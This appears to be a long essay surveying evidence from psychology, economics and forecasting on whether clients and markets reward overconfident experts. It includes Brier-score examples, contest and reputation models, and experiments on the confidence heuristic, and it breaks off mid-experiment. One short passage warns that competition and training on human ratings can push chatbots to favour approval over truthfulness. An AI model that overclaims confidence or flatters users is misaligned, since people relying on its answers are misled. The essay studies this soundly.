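# Do markets reward overconfident experts? Evidence from media, finance and forecasting, and what it suggests about AI

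## Confidence, calibration and the market for expert advice

People usually have to choose an expert before they can find out who is right. An investor picks a fund manager years before the returns come in, and a television producer books a commentator before the election. Psychologists and economists have long worried that people therefore judge experts by how sure they seem. If so, experts who overstate their certainty will take business from those who admit their doubts.

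In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that experts who admit the full extent of their ignorance "may expect to be replaced by more confident competitors" (reproduced in Milan, 2024, *Kahneman on risks from excess confidence and optimism*). His examples came from finance and medicine. One was a study that compared the autopsy results of patients who died in intensive care with the diagnoses doctors had given while the patients were alive. Doctors who had been "completely certain" were wrong 40% of the time.

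That figure is good evidence that some experts are overconfident, but it doesn't show that patients made them so. People with nothing to sell are overconfident too, so members of a profession that recruits from the general population would be overconfident even if clients never rewarded them for it. To show that the market contributes to overconfidence, researchers have to find either that clients prefer an overconfident adviser to a more candid one, or that advisers grow more overconfident when they compete for clients.

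### What overconfidence means

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, an expert's answers match what turns out to be true. Expressed confidence is how sure the expert says or appears to be, which may differ from how sure the expert is. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated expert makes with 70% confidence come true.

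Researchers have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separated in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* with the example of a student taking a quiz. Overestimation is when she thinks she got five of ten questions right but got three. Overplacement is when she thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and having people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. These ranges are far too narrow, and contain the right answer less than half the time.

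These errors don't necessarily occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores yet believe they did better. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they guess both scores to be closer to what they expected beforehand, especially other people's. Suppose a student expects a score of five on a quiz, finds it very hard and gets two. She might guess that she got three and her classmates got four, which would overestimate her own score and underplace her relative to them. Overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy found that changing how researchers asked the question could reduce it but not reverse it.

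Overprecision is the kind of overconfidence a client hears when an adviser says "I'm 95% sure", and from here on "overconfidence" means overprecision unless the text says otherwise. An economist who is overconfident in this sense may think that several rivals know more than she does and still be far too certain of her own forecast. Moore and Healy point out that overprecision and overestimation are the same for yes-or-no questions, because being too sure of an answer means overrating one's chance of being right.

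### Two advisers and a score

Two advisers each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Adviser A says "70% sure" every time and gets 70 right. Adviser B says "95% sure" every time and gets 65 right. A is perfectly calibrated, while B is slightly less accurate than A but much more confident.

The usual measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for the event and for its absence, so his original scale ran from 0 to 2. The version commonly used for yes-or-no questions runs from 0 to 1.

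A's gap is 0.3 for each right answer and 0.7 for each wrong one, so the average squared gap is 0.70 × 0.09 + 0.30 × 0.49 = 0.21. B's gap is 0.05 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one, which gives an average of 0.65 × 0.0025 + 0.35 × 0.9025 = 0.3175. Someone who knew nothing and said "50%" to every question would score 0.25, so B's advice, taken at face value, is worse than having no advice.

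If an adviser always states confidence *c* and is right a fraction *p* of the time, the Brier score equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)². The first term depends only on how much the adviser knows, and the second only on miscalibration. For B, the first term is 0.2275 and the second, which reflects overconfidence, is 0.09. The two advisers' scores differ by 0.1075, of which only 0.0175 comes from B knowing less.

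A client who sees no outcomes sees none of this.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on every question | 70% | 95% |
| Right answers a trusting client expects, out of 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Actual right answers, out of 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Brier score a trusting client expects | 0.21 | 0.0475 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.21 | 0.3175 |

Judging by the advisers' own claims, B is by far the better expert, so a client who believes those claims has good reason to hire B.

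It takes a client a long time to tell which adviser is more accurate, but much less time to tell that B is overclaiming. Over ten questions, B will get more right than A about 30% of the time by luck alone, if their mistakes are independent. But a person who really was right 95% of the time would make two or more mistakes in ten questions only about 9% of the time, whereas B will do so about 91% of the time. So even modest accuracy feedback, meaning information the client gets about whether past advice was right, ought to expose B fairly quickly, provided that B put a number on each claim and somebody kept count.

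Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He assumed that someone checks the forecasts against what happens. That is fair for a weather office, where forecasters learn within hours whether it rained and a colleague records the result, but most people who buy advice have nobody to keep such a record for them.

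### Why clients can rarely keep count

The results of expert advice often take a long time to appear. According to a summary of Kahneman's views on the website Clean Language, expertise depends on how well and how quickly professionals discover their mistakes, so anaesthesiologists have a better chance of developing sound intuitions than radiologists. An anaesthesiologist sees the patient respond within minutes, while a radiologist may never hear what the surgeon found. Kahneman's point was about how experts learn, but slow feedback also makes it hard for clients to judge the advice they get. Someone who takes pension advice at 35 will wait decades to learn how good it was.

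Many claims are also too vague to score. In March 1951, for example, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate at the CIA, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so a forecast of 20% would have earned a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% would have earned 0.64, where lower is better. The wording covered both forecasts, so the analysts could have claimed either one afterwards. Wark's survey of such wording, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general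 agreement about "probable" and its near-synonyms, but much disagreement about other expressions.

It is also hard to judge advice even when its result is clear and prompt, because the value of advice lies in the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. A patient who recovers after a treatment might have recovered without it. A company that closes a factory on a consultant's advice and survives can't see how it would have done if it had kept the factory open.

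Clients in this position can't easily opt out, either. *When Advisors' True Intentions Are in Question*, a study of bank customers, describes how people seek financial advice because they are uncertain about a risky decision, and are then unsure whether the advice is any good.

### Three routes to an overconfident profession

If clients do favour advisers like B, a profession could fill up with such advisers in several ways, and the client would hear the same "95% sure" in every case.

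One explanation is selection, in which clients pick people who are sincerely too sure of themselves and the more candid candidates leave for other work. Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, was describing such people when he wrote of the "sincere overconfidence of professionals who do not know they are out of their depth". Selection works only if a person's overconfidence persists, so that someone who seemed too sure at the interview is still too sure on the job.

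Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence is a lasting trait. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, had baseball fans predict games, solve visual puzzles and guess strangers' weights from photographs. Overestimation on one task barely predicted overestimation on another (an average correlation of 0.12), and the same was true of overplacement (0.10). Overprecision was much more consistent across tasks (0.68), but that figure comes from a single type of question, about how widely other participants' scores would spread. When Li and colleagues had people express certainty about the same answer through a rating scale, a bet, a range and a set of probabilities, the measures barely correlated (0.11 on average). By contrast, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, used the statistical methods of personality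 research and found a "core overconfidence" that stays stable over both short and long periods. So there is probably a lasting trait for the market to select, though it's unclear how much of what a client notices at a first meeting reflects it.

Experts may also exaggerate on purpose. An expert who privately thinks the chance is 65% might say 95% because it sells. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) showed 120 participants a grid of black and white squares that indicated how likely it was that a coin lay in a black urn or a white one. Participants then advised a client and stated how confident they were. They overstated what the grid supported, and did so more when the client had been ignoring them. Misreading the grid could explain a constant excess of confidence, but it does not explain well why the excess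 changed with the client's attention. Some professions teach the habit. According to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, a first-hand account of medical training, many students are told to act more confident, including when they are wrong or unsure.

The last possibility is that experts start out exaggerating and come to believe it. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others of it. When they could look for information about how they had done, they tended to search in ways that produced favourable results, and the extra confidence then made them more persuasive. The study measured overestimation, so it applies to overprecision only by analogy. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question outside the laboratory, at international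 debating competitions where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and grew more confident in its position. Because sides were random, the result can't be explained by people arguing for what they already think. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

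The remedy depends on whether B is knowingly exaggerating or believes the 95%. Paying B by Brier score should bring a knowing exaggeration down to 65% immediately, but if B believes the 95%, it changes nothing until B has seen enough results to stop believing it.

### The argument in four premises

The case that markets reward overconfident experts comes down to this:

1. Clients cannot cheaply observe how accurate an expert is.
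2. They take the expert's confidence as a sign of accuracy.
3. Experts compete for clients' choice.
4. Overclaiming costs an expert less than becoming more accurate.

If all four premises hold, the choices of clients, employers and audiences will make overconfident experts more common or more influential than their accuracy merits. This process, called market selection here, doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. But each premise is an empirical claim that may hold in one trade and fail in another.

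Clients care about the quality of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled experiments on how far people move their own answers towards an adviser's, and found that they moved 48% of the way for advisers they perceived as good and 32% for advisers they perceived as poor. People's impression of an adviser's accuracy predicted how much they used the advice, but the adviser's actual accuracy did not. Advisers may therefore gain influence by sounding sure, because people often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. The habit is sensible wherever confident people do tend to know more, but overconfident advisers can still benefit from it if clients don't discount enough for confident people who don't know more.

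*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice and competition made advisers more overconfident.

The premise that overclaiming is easier than becoming more accurate holds only while nobody keeps score. B would have to study to get from 65 right answers to 70, but can go from saying "65% sure" to "95% sure" with no effort. Once a client hires on the basis of a track record, a dated list of past claims scored against outcomes, B can improve that score by 0.09 just by admitting to 65%, and overclaiming hurts B more than anything else B does. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often real clients get such records and whether they use them.

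People worried about AI cite the argument for two reasons. Companies compete to sell chatbots to users who often can't check the answers, and training on human ratings can favour approval over truthfulness. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) notes the second risk, drawing on earlier research. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), which models competition between machine-learning providers, also warns that competition can drive providers to exploit users' behavioural weaknesses.

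## Economic models of why overclaiming can pay

Economists have long argued that people with wrong beliefs should not last in business. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 compared competition between firms to natural selection. Firms that make good decisions earn profits and grow, while firms that make bad ones run out of money, whether or not anyone in them understands why. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how other economists extended the argument to investors. In 1964, Cootner reasoned that traders who forecast share prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would have a growing influence on prices. If the same were true of people who sell advice, competition would eliminate overconfidence among experts.

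Alchian's version of the argument was more modest than Friedman's. He thought a survivor only had to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. On that view, competition within a profession where everyone is overconfident would favour the least overconfident experts, who would still be overconfident.

### Why wrong beliefs cost traders money

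Suppose two traders bet every day on an event that happens 70% of the time. Both save the same fraction of their wealth and split those savings between a ticket that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is. The accurate trader puts 70% on the event and 30% against it, while the overconfident trader puts 95% on it and 5% against it.

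On days when the event happens, the overconfident trader does better, and the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the overconfident trader's is multiplied by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.737. On days when it doesn't happen, the accurate trader has six times as much of each dollar on the winning ticket, so the ratio is multiplied by six. In ten typical days the event happens on seven and doesn't on three, so the ratio grows by a factor of 0.737⁷ × 6³, or about 25. Ticket prices don't affect this result, because both traders pay the same prices.

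Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that if traders care equally about the future and choose for themselves how much to save, those who make accurate predictions end up with the wealth and the others drop out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that this selection happens whenever markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible contingency. Which traders survive then depends only on their patience and beliefs. Traders sell whatever they would have owned in futures they consider practically impossible, so a trader with wrong beliefs cheaply sells what they would have owned in the future that actually happens.

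This result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real markets are. Blume and Easley give the example of traders who are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Rational traders may respond by spending more now and saving less, which is the right decision at those prices but shrinks their share of the wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues worked out the exact conditions under which poor forecasters survive, and concluded that the selection argument holds for some broad classes of economy but can't be extended much further. *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) shows that a market so large that it is modelled as a continuum of traders can favour lucky traders with wrong beliefs over skilled ones, although prices still end up efficient.

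De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market because they take more risk. Their model took prices as fixed. Blume and Easley object that the traders in that model aren't trading with each other. If they were, prices would come to reflect the overconfident traders' beliefs, and rational traders could profit by betting against them.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Overconfidence and Market Performance*, Wang, Friedman and Bowen gave participants private information of varying quality and let them trade an asset. In the most realistic version, where traders didn't know how good other people's information was, overconfidence reduced experienced traders' profits. In some of the simpler versions it increased them. Trading had no systematic effect on how overconfident people were, even where overconfidence lost them money. So if selection works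 at all, it works through the losses of people who are wrong.

### Why advisers can escape

The main reason to doubt that the argument carries over to advice is that overconfident advisers lose their clients' money rather than their own. Overconfident traders bear their losses even if nobody tracks their record. An adviser's income suffers only if the client notices the loss, blames the advice and leaves, and if prospective clients then hear about it.

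Adviser B, from the earlier example, says "95% sure" to every question and is right 65% of the time. Clients who act on B's claims get poorer, so the market selects against people who believe B. But B does fine as long as new clients with money keep arriving. Blume and Easley similarly argue that a badly run firm can stay open as long as investors with mistaken expectations are willing to fund it, so the firm's survival depends on whether those investors survive in the market.

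B would lose money on average if clients could insist on a bet. Someone who is 95% sure should be willing to stake $19 to win $1. B would win that bet 65% of the time and lose it 35%, for an average loss of $6. Few advisers offer such a bet or are asked for one.

### Contests that only one forecaster can win

Checking forecasts against outcomes can make overclaiming worse if clients give all their business to whoever scored best. This can happen even with the Brier score, which penalises overclaiming.

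Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and know that they agree. Whoever gets the better Brier score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. The higher forecast scores better if the event happens, and the lower one does if it doesn't. So the forecaster who reports the higher number wins 70% of the time.

If both forecasters honestly say 70%, each wins half the time. If one says 71% instead, that forecaster's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, and the other's falls to 30%. The other can then say 72%, and so on until both say 100%. At that point neither can go higher, and a forecaster who went lower would win only if the event didn't happen, which is 30% of the time.

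Neither forecaster has gained from this, since each again wins half the time. But the expected Brier score of each forecast has worsened from 0.21 to 0.30, so the client would be better off with a forecaster who always said "50%". The client also can't work out what the forecasters really believe, because they would have ended up at 100% even if they had privately agreed on 55% or 90%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed a version in which forecasters care about both their own score and beating a rival. They found that competitive forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than they believe, so even forecasters whose private beliefs are perfectly calibrated can look overconfident. A client can still get well-calibrated probabilities by adjusting correctly for the exaggeration,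 but not by taking the reports at face value.

Rewarding accuracy as well as winning discourages overclaiming only if the prize for winning is small. Suppose each forecaster in the example must also pay a dollar per point of Brier score. A forecaster who lowers their forecast from 100% to an honest 70% saves 9 cents on average, but their chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.3. So both will stay at 100% if the prize is worth more than 45 cents.

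This can happen even when forecasters disagree. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. People who enter real contests understand this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

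Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest must pick its winner partly by chance if honesty is to be strictly the best policy. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. In one version for two forecasters, the one with the better Brier score wins with a probability of one half plus half the difference between their scores. A forecaster who honestly said 70% in the first example would then have about a 54.5% chance of beating a rival who said 100%. Honesty becomes the best policy, but the worse forecast wins almost as often as the better one. Over many independent events, the organiser can run a separate lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

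Misreporting may also be less of a problem in contests over several events than in contests over one. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) identifies settings in which forecasters competing for the top score will report roughly what they believe. According to the paper, this should hold in contests such as geopolitical tournaments, where the number of events is not too large. It also gives a counterexample, so organisers can't assume that adding events will keep forecasters honest.

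These incentives can arise without a formal contest. If a crash makes one forecaster famous and the public forgets everyone who gave it a 30% chance, forecasters are competing for a single prize over a single event, which is when they gain most from exaggerating.

### Reputation and the pull of the consensus

Experts who want to look well informed sometimes do better by agreeing with everyone else than by making bold claims. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives some private information, makes a report, and cares only about how well informed she seems once the outcome is known. (Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff.) The paper proves that, in general, she won't report her information honestly.

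Suppose an economist's private analysis of whether a recession is coming is right 65% of the time, and public data put the chance of a recession at 20%. Her analysis points to a recession. Combining the two by Bayes' rule puts the chance of a recession at 32%. Her client will think better of her if her prediction comes true, and no recession is still the more likely outcome, so she predicts no recession. She would have made the same prediction if her analysis had pointed the other way, so the client learns nothing from her.

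If the public data had put the chance of no recession at only 60%, the same analysis would have led her to think a recession was 55% likely, and she would have said so. The switch comes at 65%, where the public data are as reliable as she is. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this prediction in the laboratory and found that people were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, though they misreported even when honesty could have been in their interest.

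*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that the same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. Suppose the consensus is that the economy will grow by 2%, a forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. A client who expects honesty and hears 3% will infer that her private information pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she would look better informed if the client thought her private information had pointed to 3%. To give that impression, she forecasts 2.5%.

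Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecast at face value. In the model's equilibrium, her wish to be seen as a good forecaster makes her less useful to them, because she can credibly tell them whether her information lies above or below the consensus, but not by how much.

The models so far assume that the expert knows no more about her own ability than the client does. If she knows that she is good, she may want to exaggerate. Able forecasters have better private information and put more weight on it, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from the consensus. If clients know this, a forecast far from the consensus suggests ability, and a forecaster can try to look more able than she is by making her forecast more extreme. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that forecasters have this incentive when clients take a forecast to be the expert's honest overall view. They also found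 that exaggerating can't fool a fully rational client, who will allow for it.

The temptation to overclaim is probably strongest when clients never find out what happened. In Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model, managers know how good their own information is, and the market judges them on their decisions without seeing the results. The managers exaggerate even though the market understands what they are doing. An adviser whose clients get no feedback on accuracy is in a similar position.

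Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that experts who care about their reputation relative to their rivals behave just as they would without competition, as long as their information is independent and each expert's payoff is an average over what clients believe about everyone's ability. The proof doesn't cover a market where the expert with the best reputation gets all the business. This suggests that if competition makes experts overconfident, the number of competitors matters less than how steeply rewards rise near the top.

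The models therefore give different answers depending on what clients reward and what experts know:

| Situation | Effect on what experts report |
|---|---|
| Only the best-scoring forecaster wins | Exaggeration |
| Clients judge each expert against the outcome, and experts don't know their own ability | A pull towards the consensus |
| Clients judge each expert against the outcome, and experts do know their own ability | Often exaggeration |
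| Clients never see the outcome, and experts know their own ability | Exaggeration |
| There is no prior consensus | Honesty can be the best policy |

In the reputation models, exaggerating means making a forecast that is too far from the consensus. This isn't quite the same as claiming too much certainty, but in both cases the forecaster acts as if her private information were better than it is, just as a sincerely overconfident forecaster would.

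Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the contest and reputation motives in a single model, in which forecasters report honestly only if the two motives cancel out exactly. They estimated the model on 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week published for the years 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, when 0.13 would have produced the most accurate forecasts. They were therefore exaggerating, and the estimates suggested that they were driven mainly by the contest motive and little by the reputation motive.

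This is weaker evidence for the contest theory than it looks. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that plain overconfidence would produce the same pattern, and that forecasters might differ because they started from different views of the economy. They also found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters, where being right brings no public credit, were even more spread out than Business Week's. If forecasters exaggerated only to win attention, the anonymous forecasts should have been closer together. Forecasters may send the survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, which people in the industry say is common. Many may also believe their own exaggerated forecasts.

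### Investment records that an unskilled manager can copy

Foster and Young (2008) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that fund managers' audited yearly results are weaker evidence of skill than they appear to be, though most other experts seem to have even less to show. Hedge funds typically charge a yearly fee of 1% to 2% of the money they manage, plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many don't tell investors how they made their returns.

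An unskilled manager can exploit this by staking the whole fund each year on a gamble that gains 11.1% with probability 0.9 and loses everything otherwise. The bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.111 ≈ 1, so the client gains nothing on average. A manager could do something similar by selling insurance against a rare disaster, collecting premiums in most years and losing everything when the disaster comes.

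The chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If 1,000 managers with no skill did this, about 590 would gain 11.1% every year for five years, and their clients' money would grow by 69% in total. An investor who saw only the yearly returns could not tell these managers apart from those who earned the same returns through skill.

The strategy also pays the manager well for doing nothing of value. Suppose clients withdraw their gains, so the fund starts each year with $100 million. The manager earns a $2.2 million bonus in each good year. Allowing for the chance of ruin, the manager can expect about 3.7 good years out of five, and so about $8.2 million in bonuses.

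Changing when or how managers are paid doesn't fix this. If clients hold back all bonuses until the end of the fifth year, the manager still has a 59% chance of collecting them. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) calculated that unskilled managers can take substantial amounts even when clients postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties for poor performance. They concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using their return histories alone, though it may help if investors can see what a manager is holding and why.

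In their earlier paper, they warned that unskilled managers might drive out skilled ones, as in a market for "lemons" (bad used cars). Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars decline to sell.

A long and impressive record is still some evidence of skill. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a client's money by some factor before going bust is at most one divided by that factor, which is why a 69% gain goes with a 59% chance of success (1/1.69). A manager without skill has at most a 50% chance of doubling the money relative to the benchmark, and at most a 5% chance of multiplying it by twenty. But five good years are often enough to attract investors, and they are easy to fake.

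The manager in this example overclaims without stating a probability. Steady returns make the strategy look safe to investors, and safer with each good year, although the chance of ruin in the following year is still 10%.

### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

The fund manager's trick works because investors see only gains and losses. Clients who ask for probabilities get more information, but theorems in statistics and game theory show that an expert who knows nothing can also pass many tests of probability forecasts.

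A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day will be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. This forecaster still needs to know how often it rains. But Foster and Vohra proved in 1998, as Marinovic and colleagues recount, that even someone who knows nothing about the weather can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitably complicated way.

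Sandroni, who had proved the theorem about traders, showed in 2003 that the problem affects every test with a fixed end date, not just tests of calibration. His proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who sets the true odds of rain. If the opponent announced those odds first, the forecaster could pass by repeating them, since a reasonable test has to pass people who state the true odds. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a forecaster who can randomise does just as well without hearing the odds. So some way of randomising is likely to pass the test whatever the true odds are, and an ignorant forecaster can use it.

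Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided that the decision to fail an expert depends only on the forecasts and outcomes up to that point. Al-Najjar and Weinstein found a partial solution: test two experts against each other by comparing the probabilities each assigned to the outcomes that occurred. If one expert knows the true odds, an ignorant rival can't reliably do as well without making nearly the same forecasts. But if neither does noticeably better, the client can't tell whether both know the truth or both know nothing.

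According to Marinovic and colleagues, ignorant experts also lose their advantage if the tester can rule out some of the ways the world might work, or if experts have to submit theories simple enough to compute. These assumptions are reasonable in many trades. The random strategies are also elaborate, and ordinary advisers are unlikely to be using them.

An ignorant forecaster who follows Foster and Vohra's method passes by being calibrated, so the theorems don't help an overconfident adviser like B, who is not calibrated. They do show that clients shouldn't mistake calibration for knowledge. Suppose a second forecaster in the rainy city says "50%" on half the days and "10%" on the other half, and both forecasts are calibrated. The second forecaster, who can tell wetter days from drier ones, will have a Brier score of 0.17, which is better than the 0.21 of the forecaster who always says "30%".

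### How many answers it takes

Clients who want to know which of two advisers is more accurate need a lot of data. Adviser A is right 70% of the time, against B's 65%. Suppose a client counts only right and wrong answers, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, the number of answers needed from each is about

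(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,400.

At one scored answer a week, that would take about 26 years.

Comparing Brier scores is much quicker, because most of the gap in scores between A and B comes from B's overclaiming. By the same kind of calculation, this comparison needs about 150 answers from each.

Ignoring A and testing B's claim to be right 95% of the time is even quicker. If that claim were true, B would make three or more mistakes in ten answers only about 1% of the time. A client who fires any adviser claiming 95% accuracy after three mistakes has, within twelve answers, an 85% chance of catching B and only a 2% chance of firing an adviser whose claim was true.

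A client who could never work out which adviser knows more can still find out within a few months that adviser B is overclaiming, as long as B gave a number and the client wrote it down.

Smaller exaggerations are harder to catch. If B claimed to be 75% sure instead of 95%, and was still right 65% of the time, it would take about 160 answers to have the same 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration. Scoring can therefore stop extreme overconfidence quickly, but an adviser who exaggerates by ten percentage points could go undetected for about three years of weekly forecasts.

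## Experiments on how people judge a confident adviser

A client who wrote down every forecast would soon catch an adviser like B. Psychologists have used invented advisers to study what clients do in practice. Real people who sound confident often know more, so someone who follows them may be responding to their knowledge rather than their manner. With an invented adviser, the experimenter can raise the confidence without changing the accuracy.

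### The confidence heuristic

The best-known evidence for the confidence heuristic is Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In three experiments, college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who stated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Two thirds said they would rather hire that adviser, according to *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release from Stone's employer, Wake Forest University.

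*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes an experiment with two advisers who always agreed about which way a stock would go. If the calibrated adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one said 80%. Both were right on 18 of the 24 stocks, but the second adviser's greater confidence led students to think that adviser knew more and had been right more often.

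The students may also have preferred the overconfident adviser because that adviser's number was closer to what happened whenever the advisers were right. A student who compared the advisers after each stock would have picked the overconfident one 18 times out of 24. The calibrated adviser did better overall only because its errors were smaller on the other six. If the calibrated adviser had said 75% every time and the overconfident one 90%, their Brier scores would have been about 0.19 and 0.21. Few people would notice that difference without calculating it. Price and Stone acknowledged that students might have found the more extreme forecasts easier to tell apart.

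Still, a student who counted mistakes could have caught the overclaiming. In the same simplified example, someone who really was right 90% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of making six or more mistakes in 24.

### Witnesses who make a mistake

Confidence can also make people less credible when they get something wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge witnesses in invented court cases. In one experiment, described in Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one version of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness also made a mistake, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim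 said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony had no mistake, but less credible when it did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the mistake was as likely to get a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. After that, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

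It is reasonable for a mistake to reduce a juror's trust in a confident witness more than in an unsure one. Suppose that half the witnesses who sound certain are right 95% of the time and the other half only 50% of the time, while every witness who sounds unsure is right 60% of the time. Before any mistake, a juror should expect a certain-sounding witness to be right 72.5% of the time. But an unreliable witness in this group is ten times as likely to make a given mistake as a reliable one, so after one mistake the juror should lower that estimate to 54%. The estimate for an unsure witness stays at 60%, because the juror already knew that all such witnesses make mistakes at the same rate.

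Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know*, concluded that people assume others are well calibrated until they see evidence to the contrary. Sah and colleagues call the resulting prediction the calibration hypothesis. It holds that once people can see how accurate advisers are, they will trust those whose confidence matches their accuracy and trust overconfident ones less. When people have no information about accuracy, the calibration hypothesis and the confidence heuristic both predict that they will favor the more confident adviser.

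People seem to learn to judge informants by their calibration. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, found that adults discredited badly calibrated informants, while children of five and six did not. The children considered confidence and accuracy, but not whether the two matched.

### Guessing strangers' weights

Sah and colleagues tested both hypotheses, then varied how hard it was to find out whether the adviser was right. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants divided 100% among 14 ten-pound bands according to how likely they thought each one was. An adviser then named one band and a level of confidence, for example 65% confidence that the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds, and participants could revise their answers. The researchers told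 participants that the adviser had seen a full-body photograph, which gave them good reason to listen. More accurate answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

Each participant had one of four advisers, who combined high or low confidence with high or low accuracy. The confident advisers stated 95% confidence on average and the unconfident ones 30%. On the first five photographs, the accurate advisers were always right and the inaccurate ones were always wrong, by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each of these photographs. The last five photographs were meant to show how much influence each adviser still had. On these, all the advisers gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants no longer saw the true weights.

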